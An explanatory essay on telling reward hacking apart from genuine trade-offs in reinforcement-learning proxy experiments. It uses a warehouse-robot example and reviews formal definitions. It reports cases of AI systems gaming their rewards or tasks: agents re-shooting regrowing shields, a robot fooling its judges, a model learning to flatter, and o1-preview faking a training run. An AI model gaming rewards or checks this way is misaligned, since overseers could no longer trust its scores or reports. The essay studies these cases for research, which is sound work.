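# Telling reward hacking from trade-offs between objectives in reinforcement-learning proxy experiments

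## The question, the terms and a worked example

In reinforcement learning, reward hacking usually means that a system earns a high score on the reward its designers wrote down while doing badly at what they wanted. Researchers study it with proxy experiments, in which they train a system on one reward, the proxy, and then judge it on another objective that they kept out of training. Often the proxy score rises while the held-out score falls. That pattern may be reward hacking, but it may also be a trade-off between the two objectives.

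But the pattern can come about in more than one way. For example, one delivery company pays its drivers by the parcel and gets more deliveries but also more road accidents. Its parcel count is accurate, but safety, which the company also cares about, has got worse. This is a trade-off. Another company pays by the barcode scan, and some of its drivers scan the same parcel twice. This is exploitation, a rise in the score that comes from a fault in the measure. Both companies would see the number they pay for go up and their overall results get worse.

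### Policies, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward for them. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug nearer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training consists of changing it.

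Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The sum over a single run is the return. Since chance usually enters into both the environment and the agent's choices, what matters is the average over all the runs a policy might produce, its expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that can make later rewards count for less. The "score" or "reward" that a paper reports for a policy is generally an estimate of this quantity from a limited number of runs.

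Optimisation is the search for a policy with a higher expected return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a process that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends to move towards those with higher reward. The search is not guaranteed to find the best policy available, so when a trained policy does badly on some other measure, the search may have missed a better one.

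### Proxies and held-out objectives

Designers often cannot directly reward what they want. Sometimes the goal is reached too rarely for the agent to learn from it. In the dungeon game NetHack, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Learning agents do this so seldom that researchers commonly reward the game score instead. Dharna and colleagues recount that many high-scoring agents at a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over. In other cases the goal is hard to measure. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) mentions recommender systems, whose engineers want to improve users' well-being but use clicks or watch-time instead.

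Pan and colleagues also ran a proxy experiment, using nine proxies across four simulated settings (road traffic, epidemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game). They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the reward that the researchers considered the true one. The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies. In one traffic setting, the proxy was the average speed of the cars, while the true reward depended on commute time. The larger policy networks learned to stop a car on the slip road from merging. The many cars already on the highway kept up their speed, so the average speed rose, but the average commute got much longer because the passengers in the stopped car went nowhere.

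The literature mostly calls the held-out objective the "true reward". Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats that as an idealisation. In Wahi's view, a study has only another measurement, such as independent tests or an expert's review, and should state what that measurement captures. "Held-out objective" is the safer name because it means only that nobody trained on it. A separate term, "intended quantity", is useful for what the designers meant the proxy to measure in the world, which may be only part of what they care about.

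A proxy usually looks sensible at the start. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. Optimisation can then break the correlation. The base policy is also the baseline for judging whether a trained policy has become worse. This baseline is usually the policy before optimisation, but it can be another accepted policy, such as the "trusted policy" in Pan and colleagues, which humans had checked and found acceptable though not the best possible.

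### Components, dominance and the frontier

A held-out objective tends to combine several aims. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir whose operators want to supply farmers in the irrigation season and keep the shores from flooding. Storing more water for the farmers raises the risk of a flood. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps such aims separate. At each step, the agent receives a list of rewards, one for each component, where a component is something the designer wants for its own sake. A policy then has a list of expected returns instead of a single one.

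Policies are harder to rank by a list of component scores than by a single number. One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. Nobody who cares about those components has a reason to prefer the dominated policy, whatever their priorities. Very often, though, each of two policies is better on some component, and *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) calls such a pair non-dominated. The frontier, or Pareto front, is the set of achievable policies that no other achievable policy dominates. Improving on a frontier policy in one component therefore requires losing in another. If a policy is off the frontier, some achievable policy improves on it in at least one component without losing in any.

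Choosing a single policy from the frontier requires priorities, and the simplest way to express them is a weighted sum of the components. The sum ranks all the policies, but it doesn't show how well each policy did on each component. The weights can also be wrong. Pan and colleagues use the term "misweighting" for cases where the proxy and the true reward contain the same components but weight them differently.

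### The warehouse robot

Suppose a company trains a robot to move parcels through a warehouse and rewards it for every scan its barcode reader logs. The company wants delivered parcels and a safe floor, and it rewards scans only because a delivery normally produces one.

L is the number of logged scans, D is the number of parcels delivered and S is floor safety, with a higher S meaning a safer floor. L is the proxy and D is the intended quantity. The held-out objective is G = D + 1.5S, with D and S as its components, so the company values a point of safety at one and a half parcels. The figures below are expected values, so luck doesn't affect them.

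| Policy | Parcels delivered, D | Floor safety, S | Logged scans, L (the proxy) | G = D + 1.5S | Scans without a delivery, L − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| A | 9 | 1 | 9 | 10.5 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 10.5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 9 | 10.5 | 6 |

Policy A is a trade-off between deliveries and safety. The robot delivers nine parcels and logs nine scans, so the reader is counting correctly and the four extra scans correspond to four extra parcels. Safety drops from 5 to 1. At the company's weights, the extra parcels add 4 to G and the lost safety subtracts 6, so G falls by 2.

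Under policy C, the robot repeatedly passes the same parcels in front of the reader. It logs nine scans and delivers three parcels, two fewer than under the base policy, presumably because rescanning takes time. Safety is unchanged. G again falls by 2, entirely because of the lost deliveries. This is exploitation, and similar cases occur in practice. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the combat game StarCraft II whose reward counted damage to enemy units, including damage to shields that grow back. The agents let the shields recover and then shot them down again, which raised the damage count without bringing the enemy closer to defeat.

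Policy B does some of each. The robot delivers one more parcel than under the base policy, three of its nine scans are repeats, and safety falls by two points. The extra parcel adds 1 to G and the drop in safety subtracts 3, for the same net loss of 2.

The base policy dominates C because it is equally safe and delivers more parcels. It does not dominate A or B, which both deliver more parcels than it does. Four rows are not enough to tell whether A lies on the frontier. If the robot could also deliver nine parcels with a safety of 3, that policy would dominate A, and some of A's loss in safety would have produced no extra deliveries.

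### Two totals cannot settle the question

Suppose an observer has only the two totals, as readers of many proxy experiments do. In A, B and C alike, the proxy score rises from 5 to 9 and the held-out score falls from 12.5 to 10.5. Any rule that classifies the result from these totals alone must therefore give all three cases the same label. "Exploitation" would be wrong for A, "trade-off" would be wrong for C, and "some of each" would be right only for B.

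More data would not help, because the figures in the table are already exact and further runs would only confirm them. Nor would a number computed from the totals. Wahi defines a signed gap, the proxy score minus the task score, and recommends comparing it with the gap at the base policy. In the warehouse that gap moves from −7.5 to −1.5 under all three policies. (It also depends on the units of the two scores, as Wahi warns.)

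Even the full history of the two totals during training may not be enough to tell A from C. Suppose the robot chooses at random at the start of each run, following A with probability p and the base policy otherwise. Its expected proxy score is 5 + 4p and its expected held-out score is 12.5 − 2p. Both formulas are the same if C replaces A. So a training process that drifts from the base policy towards A can produce the same pair of curves as one that drifts towards C.

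The numbers in this example were chosen so that three different policies give the same result, but the problem does not depend on that coincidence. When G is 10.5, the observer knows only that D equals 10.5 − 1.5S. With nine logged scans and at most one scan's worth of credit per delivery, the real number of parcels could be anything from nine, with safety at 1, to zero, with safety at 7. The proxy score does not narrow this range, because the observer does not know whether to trust the proxy.

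A related difficulty arises in multi-objective reinforcement learning, even when the observer can see the return on each objective separately. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) built a grid world in which a submarine balances the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it, with treasures on both the left and the right of the map. Policies with nearly the same returns on both objectives can head in opposite directions. If one side of the map were, say, another country's waters, this difference would matter a great deal, but it would not be visible in the returns. An observer who sees only a single weighted total has less information still. Mone and colleagues add that their method can flag pairs of policies that behave differently but cannot determine whether the difference matters, because that depends on what people want.

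To tell A from C, the company could count parcels at the loading bay without using the robot's barcode reader. This would be a same-quantity check, a second and independent measurement of the intended quantity, and it would return 9 for A, 6 for B and 3 for C. The company could also inspect the floor. This would be an other-quantity check, a measurement of a component that the designers never meant the proxy to capture. An inspection alone would show what the robot gave up but not whether the scans were genuine, since a robot can rescan parcels and drive dangerously in the same shift.

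### Why the answer matters

Wahi uses "proxy error" for both requirements that an evaluator leaves out and requirements that it assesses wrongly. The warehouse proxy L has both kinds of error, since it omits safety and miscounts deliveries. Anyone deciding what to do next has to distinguish the two, because they need different repairs.

If training has produced A, the count is sound and the company has to decide its priorities. It can add safety to the reward and choose a weight for it, or accept nine parcels and one point of safety. If a point of safety is worth w parcels, A scores 9 + w and the base policy scores 5 + 5w, so A scores higher whenever w is below 1. Two managers, one who likes A and one who hates it, may agree on every fact about the robot and disagree only about w. Hayes and colleagues argue that the people responsible for the decision should make such choices, and that engineers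 should not make them by guessing at a reward function beforehand. If the company does change the weights, the outcomes will not necessarily change in proportion, and Mone and colleagues note that a small change in weights can lead to drastically different behaviour after retraining.

If training has produced C, the company has no such decision to make, because C scores 3 + 5w, which is below the base policy's 5 + 5w for every w. The company has to repair the measurement, perhaps by rewarding only the first scan of each parcel. Dharna and colleagues collect several such repairs. A robot rewarded by human judges for grasping objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The researchers added visual cues that let the judges estimate depth. An agent playing Pokémon Red earned reward for seeing new screens and stood watching animated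 flowers and water until its designer raised the threshold for what counted as new. One repair may not be enough. After the StarCraft researchers patched the shield exploit, their agents found a way to break the simulator.

Hayes and colleagues make a similar distinction with a household example. A robot smashes a vase because it estimated that swerving would raise the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner might think the robot overestimated that risk, which would be an error of estimation. Or the owner might accept the estimate but think the risk well worth taking to save the vase, which would mean the fault is in the weights on the objectives.

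Confusing the two can lead to the wrong fix. Suppose the warehouse company sees G fall, concludes that the robot is neglecting safety, and adds safety to the reward at the right weight while leaving the scan count alone. The table below gives each policy's score under that reward and three others.

| Reward used in training | Base | A | B | C | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, the original proxy | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | A, B and C tie |
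| L + 1.5S, safety added | 12.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 16.5 | C |
| D, count repaired | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 | A |
| D + 1.5S, both changes | 12.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | Base |

If the company adds only safety, C wins by a clear margin, because rescanning a parcel endangers nobody, and the robot learns to sit still and scan. Repairing only the count favours A, the most dangerous of the four. A company whose robot has learned B needs both changes. If it makes only one, the retrained robot is likely to do more of whatever the other change would have stopped.

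## What published definitions of reward hacking settle

The warehouse company has to know whether its robot has learned A or C before it can choose a repair. Researchers have published several formal definitions of reward hacking since 2022, and nearly all of them compare a policy's return on the proxy with its return on the held-out objective. A, B and C have the same proxy return and the same held-out return, so a definition based on these returns can't distinguish A from C, or either of them from B.

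Papers that report reward hacking often rely on one of the published definitions. These definitions differ in which policies they compare and in how far the held-out score has to fall, so a result that counts as hacking under one may not count under another.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues gave what they describe as the first formal definition. It applies to two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, and a set of policies. The two rewards are a hackable pair if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

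J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ raises the return on one reward and lowers it on the other. If this doesn't happen for any two policies in the set, the pair of rewards is unhackable.

In the warehouse, let R₁ be the scan count L and R₂ the held-out objective G. Moving from the base policy to A raises L from 5 to 9 and lowers G from 12.5 to 10.5, so L and G are a hackable pair. B or C alone would also show this. The label "hackable" describes the two rewards and doesn't specify what the robot did to earn its score.

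A pair can be hackable even if the proxy has no measurement fault. Suppose the company repaired the barcode reader and rewarded actual deliveries, D. Policy A would still beat the base policy on D, by 9 to 5, and still lose on G, so D and G are also a hackable pair. Skalse and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values the three rooms equally, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. The pair is hackable even though the proxy correctly measures whether the robot has cleaned the attic.

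Skalse and colleagues then found that almost no proxies are safe from such reversals if the set of policies includes all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose their actions at random. In that case, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant, so that every policy scores the same on it, or if both rewards rank all the policies in the same order.

Allowing randomness can make an unhackable pair of rewards hackable, as the household robot shows. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and the true reward also counts the kitchen. If the robot must either clean a room or not, the pair is unhackable. A plan that scores higher on the proxy does so by at least one room, and the other plan can make up at most one room by cleaning the kitchen, so it can only tie on the true reward. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the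 attic and cleans nothing else. This plan has an expected score of 0.5 on both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The pair is now hackable because the coin toss scores higher than the kitchen plan on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

The general proof uses visit counts. A policy's visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Expected return is a weighted sum of these counts:

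J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

The sum runs over all states and actions, so returns are linear in the counts. Changing the policy changes the return by the change in each count times its reward, summed over all of them.

This makes reversals hard to avoid, even between nearly identical rewards. Suppose a robot can vary only how many parcels it delivers and how many corners it takes slowly. One reward gives 1 for each delivery, and the other also gives 0.1 for each slow corner. A change that adds one delivery and removes eleven slow corners raises the return on the first reward by 1 and lowers the return on the second by 0.1. The same change at a hundredth of the size would also produce a reversal, so only the direction of the change matters. Such a direction exists for any two non-constant rewards unless they rank all policies identically. A policy that gives every action some probability can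 shift its visit counts slightly in any direction the environment allows, so whenever such a direction exists, some pair of policies produces a reversal.

Ignoring policies that do badly on the proxy doesn't help, because Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for the set of policies whose proxy return is within any fixed margin of the best. However, for any reward and any finite list of policies that do not all behave alike, some non-constant reward forms an unhackable pair with the original one without ranking the policies identically.

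The theorem guarantees only that the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The base policy and A are such a pair, with no exploit involved. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) therefore reads too much into the theorem when it cites it as proof that exploits exist for any non-trivial proxy. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and point out that a hackable pair does not guarantee that training will produce hacking. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a policy that solves climate change, even though the two rewards would disagree about it. They also suggest ignoring reversals in which the true reward differs by less than some tolerance. A tolerance would not change the warehouse comparison, because G falls by 2 in all three cases.

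### Worse than the base policy

*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, rejects unhackability as a standard that almost no practical proxy can meet. Its own definition uses the base policy twice. The first use is in the correlation that qualifies a reward as a proxy, which has to be positive:

r = E[ (P − P̄)(H − H̄) ] / (σ_P σ_H) > 0

P and H are the proxy reward and the held-out reward for one action in one state. P̄ and H̄ are their averages and σ_P and σ_H their standard deviations. All of these, and the expectation E, are taken over the states and actions that the base policy visits. A policy π trained on such a proxy is then reward hacking if its held-out return is below the base policy's:

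J_H(π) < J_H(π_base)

Laidlaw (2025) explains both conditions in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on the paper. Someone who optimises a reward unrelated to what they want will probably get a bad result, but people wouldn't necessarily call it reward hacking. The paper's extreme example is a "proxy" equal to the true reward with its sign reversed. Designers usually have some range of behaviour in mind when they write a reward. Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic because faster traffic means shorter commutes as long as people drive as they normally do. The correlation condition is meant to capture this sense in which a proxy is reasonable.

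A definition of reward hacking also needs a threshold between mediocre and bad policies. A policy trained on an imperfect proxy will rarely be the best possible one for the true objective, and Laidlaw thinks it is probably fine if it comes reasonably close. *Correlated Proxies* sets the threshold at the base policy's performance on the true objective, because a designer whose trained policy falls below it might have been better off keeping the base policy.

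In the warehouse the line is at 12.5, and A, B and C all fall below it at 10.5, so whether they count as reward hacking depends on the correlation, which can't be calculated from the totals. Suppose the base policy takes ten steps per run and delivers a parcel on five of them. The table shows two ways its five points of safety might be spread over those steps.

| Step under the base policy | Proxy reward | Held-out reward if every step earns 0.5 safety | Held-out reward if only steps without a delivery earn safety, 1 each |
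|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery (5 steps) | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |
| No delivery (5 steps) | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Total | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Correlation with the proxy | | +1 | −1 |

If safety is spread evenly, the scan count correlates perfectly with the held-out reward, and A, B and C are all reward hacking. If the robot earns safety only on the steps where it isn't delivering, the correlation is perfectly negative. The scan count then isn't a proxy, so none of the three policies is reward hacking, even though two out of three scans in C are false. The correlation condition can therefore keep a trade-off from counting as reward hacking, but only if deliveries and safety already conflict strongly under the base policy. Because the correlation depends only on the two rewards and the base policy, the condition can't exclude A without also excluding C.

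The threshold can also exclude cases of exploitation. Suppose the robot delivered six parcels, kept safety at 5 and logged twelve scans. Half the scans would be false, but this would not be reward hacking under the definition because G would be 13.5, above the threshold of 12.5. C would not be reward hacking either if the company had started from a worse base policy with a G of 10.

In one of the test environments in *Correlated Proxies*, a robot that is supposed to water tomatoes earns extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. This is a fault in what the robot observes. In another, a controller gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, and its proxy puts the cost of the insulin ahead of the patient's health. This looks more like a trade-off, since the savings may be real. In both environments, training on the proxy produced a policy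 that did worse than the base policy, so both count as reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) later adopted the same idea of a proxy, and trains policies against a whole set of rewards that correlate sufficiently with the true one.

### Other thresholds, and degrees of harm

A definition can also compare policies with a baseline other than the base policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy misspecified if the best policy for the proxy has a lower true return than the best policy for the true reward. This standard is much stricter, because a proxy can fail it even when training on that proxy has improved on every policy the designer had before. Among the four warehouse policies, the base policy has the highest G, so A, B and C also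 fall short of the best available policy.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to judging policies against the best achievable return, because falling short of it need not harm anyone. They also criticize the definition in *Correlated Proxies* for two reasons. The designer is free to choose the base policy, so a policy that does worse than a very good base policy may still be beneficial. The definition also uses a single threshold, so a policy just below it gets the same label as a disastrous one.

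Their alternative uses two reference values. The baseline value, V∅, is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent at all. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected return of a course of events that has no connection with what people want. Formally, it comes from the simplest probability distribution over sequences of states, as measured by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and it is independent of the true reward. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

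V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

With η at 0, this only requires performance to be no better than having no agent. With η at 1, it requires the agent to have wiped out all the value that separates the existing world from an arbitrary one. Marklund and colleagues illustrate the difference with a Minecraft player who has spent a long time building a city and is about to let an AI system help. The baseline value is what the player can expect from carrying on alone. The orthogonal value is what the player would get from an arbitrary world, such as one filled with random blocks, which would almost certainly contain no city. They chose not to use the worst possible outcome as the lower reference because it represents an agent that is trying to do harm, and the usual worry is about an agent that does harm as a by-product. In Minecraft, the worst outcome would be a city built to the player's worst nightmare,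 which would be far worse for the player than random blocks.

They also work through a small grid world where the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent with an expected return of 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic because it would lose half the difference between those values.

In the warehouse, the baseline is what would happen without the robot, which need not be the base policy. Suppose staff carrying parcels by hand would achieve a G of 11.5, and the orthogonal value is 1.5. A, B and C score 10.5, which makes them 0.1-catastrophic. If the staff would achieve only 8, all three policies would be better than having no robot. In either case, the three policies get the same grade as each other, because the grade measures only how much value the company lost, not how it lost it.

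### Proxy up, independent score down

A proxy experiment usually produces a series of policies, one for each point at which the researchers saved the agent during training. Wahi gives a criterion for comparing neighbours in that series. If πₜ is the policy at step t, the sign of trouble is

J_proxy(πₜ₊₁) > J_proxy(πₜ) and J_task(πₜ₊₁) < J_task(πₜ)

J_task is an independent assessment of the task, here G. This is a reversal of the kind Skalse and colleagues define, restricted to two policies that training produced one after the other. It needs no base policy, so it can detect a decline that begins while the agent is still well above its starting point. *Correlated Proxies* would not count such a decline as hacking until the score dropped below the base policy's.

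The criterion also does not separate A from C, because training that drifts towards either one can produce the same two curves.

Wahi warns that the criterion does not cover every case of reward hacking. An agent may exploit the proxy from the start, or raise its proxy score without changing its task performance. Wahi reports an example of the second kind from a production system in which an automated judge scored a language model's work. One revision of the model's prompt raised its pass rate for giving a suitable rationale from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly because the new prompt used vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The criterion would have missed this case because the independent score did not fall.

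So the criterion can miss real exploitation, and it can also flag a policy that exploits nothing. In the warehouse example, a robot that moves steadily towards A meets the criterion at every step, even though every scan corresponds to a delivered parcel. Besides the criterion, Wahi looks at how far the evaluator disagrees with the task score and at the concrete mechanism of each exploit.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking in terms of single actions. It occurs when the proxy reward for some action in some state is much greater than the true reward. This definition seems to fit both C and A. In C, a repeat scan earns 1 on the proxy and delivers nothing. In A, a delivery made by speeding past a colleague also earns 1 on the proxy, but its true value may be negative once the company subtracts the loss of safety. Calling one reward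 "much greater" than the other also assumes that they share a scale. And because the definition requires only that such an action exists, a reward can meet it even if the trained agent never takes that action.

### Two meanings of the term

Some disagreements about reward hacking arise because people use the term for two different things, which the essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming.

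Misspecified-reward exploitation occurs when a model learns, during training, a strategy that scores highly on its training reward but that the developers would have preferred not to reward. A standard example is a boat in a racing game that learned to circle and collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. Another is a language model that learned to flatter people because flattery earned more reward than its developers intended. Nobody can diagnose this from behaviour alone, because it depends on which reward the model trained on.

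Task gaming is cheating on a task given to the model in words. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a model-training script run faster without changing what the script did. After several failed attempts, the model made the script copy a reference model and add random noise to its weights, so that it looked as if training had taken place. An observer can recognise this as cheating from the behaviour alone, without knowing how the model was trained.

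The two often occur together, as when a coding model learns to rewrite its tests because its training reward counts passed tests, but each can occur without the other. A model that learns to flatter users because flattery is rewarded isn't cheating on any task it was given. The essay also cites work in which models learned to game tasks although the labels in their training data were all correct, and other work in which training on documents about reward hacking had a similar effect. It recommends using "reward hacking" only for misspecified-reward exploitation. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* uses the term more broadly, treating a user's prompt as the proxy and the user's unstated intentions as the true reward. It regards the resulting failure as identical in structure to the one in training.

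The distinction matters when a study reports how often models cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a benchmark in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Those are rates of task gaming. They suggest that the extra training made the model more inclined to cheat, but they don't show that the training rewarded cheating.

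A proxy experiment studies misspecified-reward exploitation, since the researchers choose the training reward. This category covers more than false scores. It includes policy A as well as policy C, because the company would have preferred a reward that did not give credit for dangerous driving.

Lists of types of reward hacking don't reliably separate A from C either. Dharna and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward from an environment that has a bug or lacks a constraint, but they note that the boundary is fuzzy. Rescanning could go under either heading, because the company could fix it by paying only for deliveries or by installing a reader that ignores repeats. Dangerous driving fits the flawed reward heading reasonably well, so A and C can end up in the same category. *EvalSafetyGap* lists "under-investment in unmeasured quality dimensions", which fairly describes A, as a mechanism of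 reward hacking alongside the manipulation of tests.

### Where the weights decide the verdict

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the question of hacking versus trade-offs. It considers a language model that earns one reward for a correct answer and another for a desirable extra, such as brevity, with a formula combining the two into a single training reward. The paper defines multi-reward hacking as the case where, for every policy that maximises the combined reward, some other policy scores lower on the combined reward and higher on the true one.

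Li and colleagues' mathematical model compares two policies. The one that aims for brevity is always brief and is correct with probability η. The one that aims for correctness is brief with probability η and correct with probability η + (1 − η)ρ, where ρ reflects how often trying to be correct succeeds. If the combined reward treats correctness and brevity alike, aiming for brevity earns more whenever η and ρ are both below 1, because brevity is easier to achieve. They prove that an idealised version of GRPO, a common training method for language models, then ends up at the brevity policy from any starting point.

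Whether that is hacking depends on what the true reward is. Suppose it gives correctness a weight of w_P and brevity a smaller weight of w_A. The true return of aiming at correctness exceeds that of aiming at brevity by

(1 − η)(ρw_P − w_A)

So the brief policy is hacking exactly when ρw_P is greater than w_A. If serious effort succeeds half the time (ρ = 0.5) and the weights are w_P = 0.7 and w_A = 0.3, the model is hacking because 0.35 is greater than 0.3. If the weights are instead 0.6 and 0.4, the same model giving the same answers is not hacking, because ρw_P is now 0.3, which is less than 0.4.

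In the warehouse, whether A beats the base policy also depends on the weights, but C does worse than the base policy however much safety is worth. The table adds B to the comparison, and w is again the value of one point of safety, measured in parcels.

| Policy | Change in L | Change in D | Change in S | Below the base policy on D + wS when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +4 | −4 | w is above 1 |
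| B | +4 | +1 | −2 | w is above 0.5 |
| C | +4 | −2 | 0 | always |

Varying the weight w is not enough to identify exploitation. The verdicts on A and B both change with w, but a third of B's scans are false. A policy can also lose at every weight because training failed to find a better one.

Li and colleagues distinguish their question from the usual one in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which treats every objective as legitimate and studies the trade-offs. They measure damage against a true reward that is unavailable during training, so a policy on the frontier of its training rewards may still be hacking. They say this can happen whether the individual rewards are sound or flawed, and their experiments include a case of each, both of which count as multi-reward hacking. In the first, Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, earned equal credit for correct answers to mathematics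 problems and for responses under 200 tokens (word fragments), a reasonable preference for brevity. Its responses shrank to an average of nine tokens, and it solved 22% of problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 63% after training on correctness alone. In the second, the extra reward was given for any negative final answer, which simulates a faulty grader, since only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. Nearly all the model's answers became negative, and the share of problems solved fell to 4%.

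The paper's one diagnostic is to train briefly on each reward alone, before combining them, and measure how far the model moves from its starting behaviour. The correctness reward moved the Qwen models least in every setting, so by this measure it is the reward to trust. But the rewards for brevity and for negative answers both moved the models further, so the diagnostic does not distinguish a sound reward that conflicts with correctness from a broken one. Li and colleagues add that a small movement does not guarantee agreement with the true reward.

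There seems to be no published procedure for telling exploitation from a trade-off in a finished proxy experiment, so the tests have to be assembled from several literatures. Multi-objective reinforcement learning has methods for checking whether a better compromise was available, and research on faulty evaluators has methods for checking whether a gain on the proxy is real. Both require a list, written before training begins, of the components that the designers want for their own sake, because anyone who has seen the result can claim that whatever increased was an objective.

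## Deciding what counts as a real objective before training

A company that wants to diagnose its robot has to write a short, dated record before training begins. The record should list the components, the exchange rates the company would accept between them, the real-world quantity each proxy term stands for, and the result it would count as exploitation. The warehouse company might fill one in as follows.

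| Entry | Warehouse company's record |
|---|---|
| Components | Parcels delivered (D) and floor safety (S) |
| Exchange rate | One point of safety is worth 1.5 parcels; anything from 1.2 to 2 is acceptable |
| What the proxy stands for | Each logged scan (L) stands for one delivered parcel |
| Result that counts as exploitation | Logged scans exceed the parcels counted at the loading bay by two or more per run |

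The margin of two allows for honest miscounts. The gap between scans and parcels is zero for policy A, three for B and six for C. B and C therefore meet the company's description of exploitation, although B also involves a trade-off.

The last entry describes a mechanism (false scans) rather than a fall in G, because G falls by the same amount in all three cases. *EvalSafetyGap* treats Goodhart's law similarly. The law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. The paper lists several ways this can happen and calls for evidence of the particular mechanism, since the symptom alone doesn't identify it.

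The closest published guide to such a record is *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), which proposes eight checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 publications. Of the ten publications it studies closely, only one thoroughly describes its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a run. Knox and colleagues got the missing details by writing to the researchers. Readers of a finished experiment can seldom reconstruct what its designers wanted, so the designers should publish the record with the results.

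### Setting the exchange rates

Managers may find it hard to say how many parcels a point of safety is worth, but they can compare outcomes. Knox and colleagues use indifference points for this. The designer picks a bad, a middling and a good outcome, and asks people to choose between the middling outcome for certain and a gamble between the other two. At some probability p of the good outcome, they have no preference. If the scores reflect what they want, then

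score(middling) = p × score(good) + (1 − p) × score(bad)

In the warehouse, suppose the middle outcome is the base policy, which scores 12.5. The good outcome is nine parcels with safety still at 5, which scores 16.5, and the bad one is nine parcels with safety at 1, which scores 10.5. The equation gives p = 1/3. A company that really values a point of safety at 1.5 parcels should therefore accept a robot that delivers nine parcels but makes the floor dangerous almost two times in three. If the managers would insist on an 80% chance of a safe floor, they are valuing a point of safety at five parcels and should correct the value they recorded.

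Published reward functions can fail this check badly. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that crashes halfway, a car that stays parked and a drive that reaches its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions they could test scored the crash higher than staying parked. By the researchers' rough estimate, none of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, although one came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. A reward function can fail this check by giving collisions too little weight or by leaving them out.

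A range of acceptable rates is usually easier to defend than a single figure. Policy A does worse than the base policy whenever a point of safety is worth more than one parcel, so it fails across the company's whole range of 1.2 to 2 parcels per point. If the company had written 0.5 to 2, A would fail in only part of the range, and the managers would have to settle their priorities before calling the result a loss.

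### Why the list has to come first

Suppose the company has no list, and after training it finds that the robot has learned policy C. Someone who wants to defend the robot points out that it logged nine scans and the base policy only five, and proposes logged scans as a third component. The base policy dominates C on deliveries and safety alone, but not when scans are included, because C has more of them. C now looks like a compromise that gives up two parcels for four extra scans, and it gets the higher total if a scan counts for more than half a parcel.

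If the proxy is listed as a real objective, comparing a trained policy with the base policy will almost never reveal exploitation. Training on a proxy normally raises the proxy score above the base policy's, and the base policy can't dominate a policy that beats it on a listed objective.

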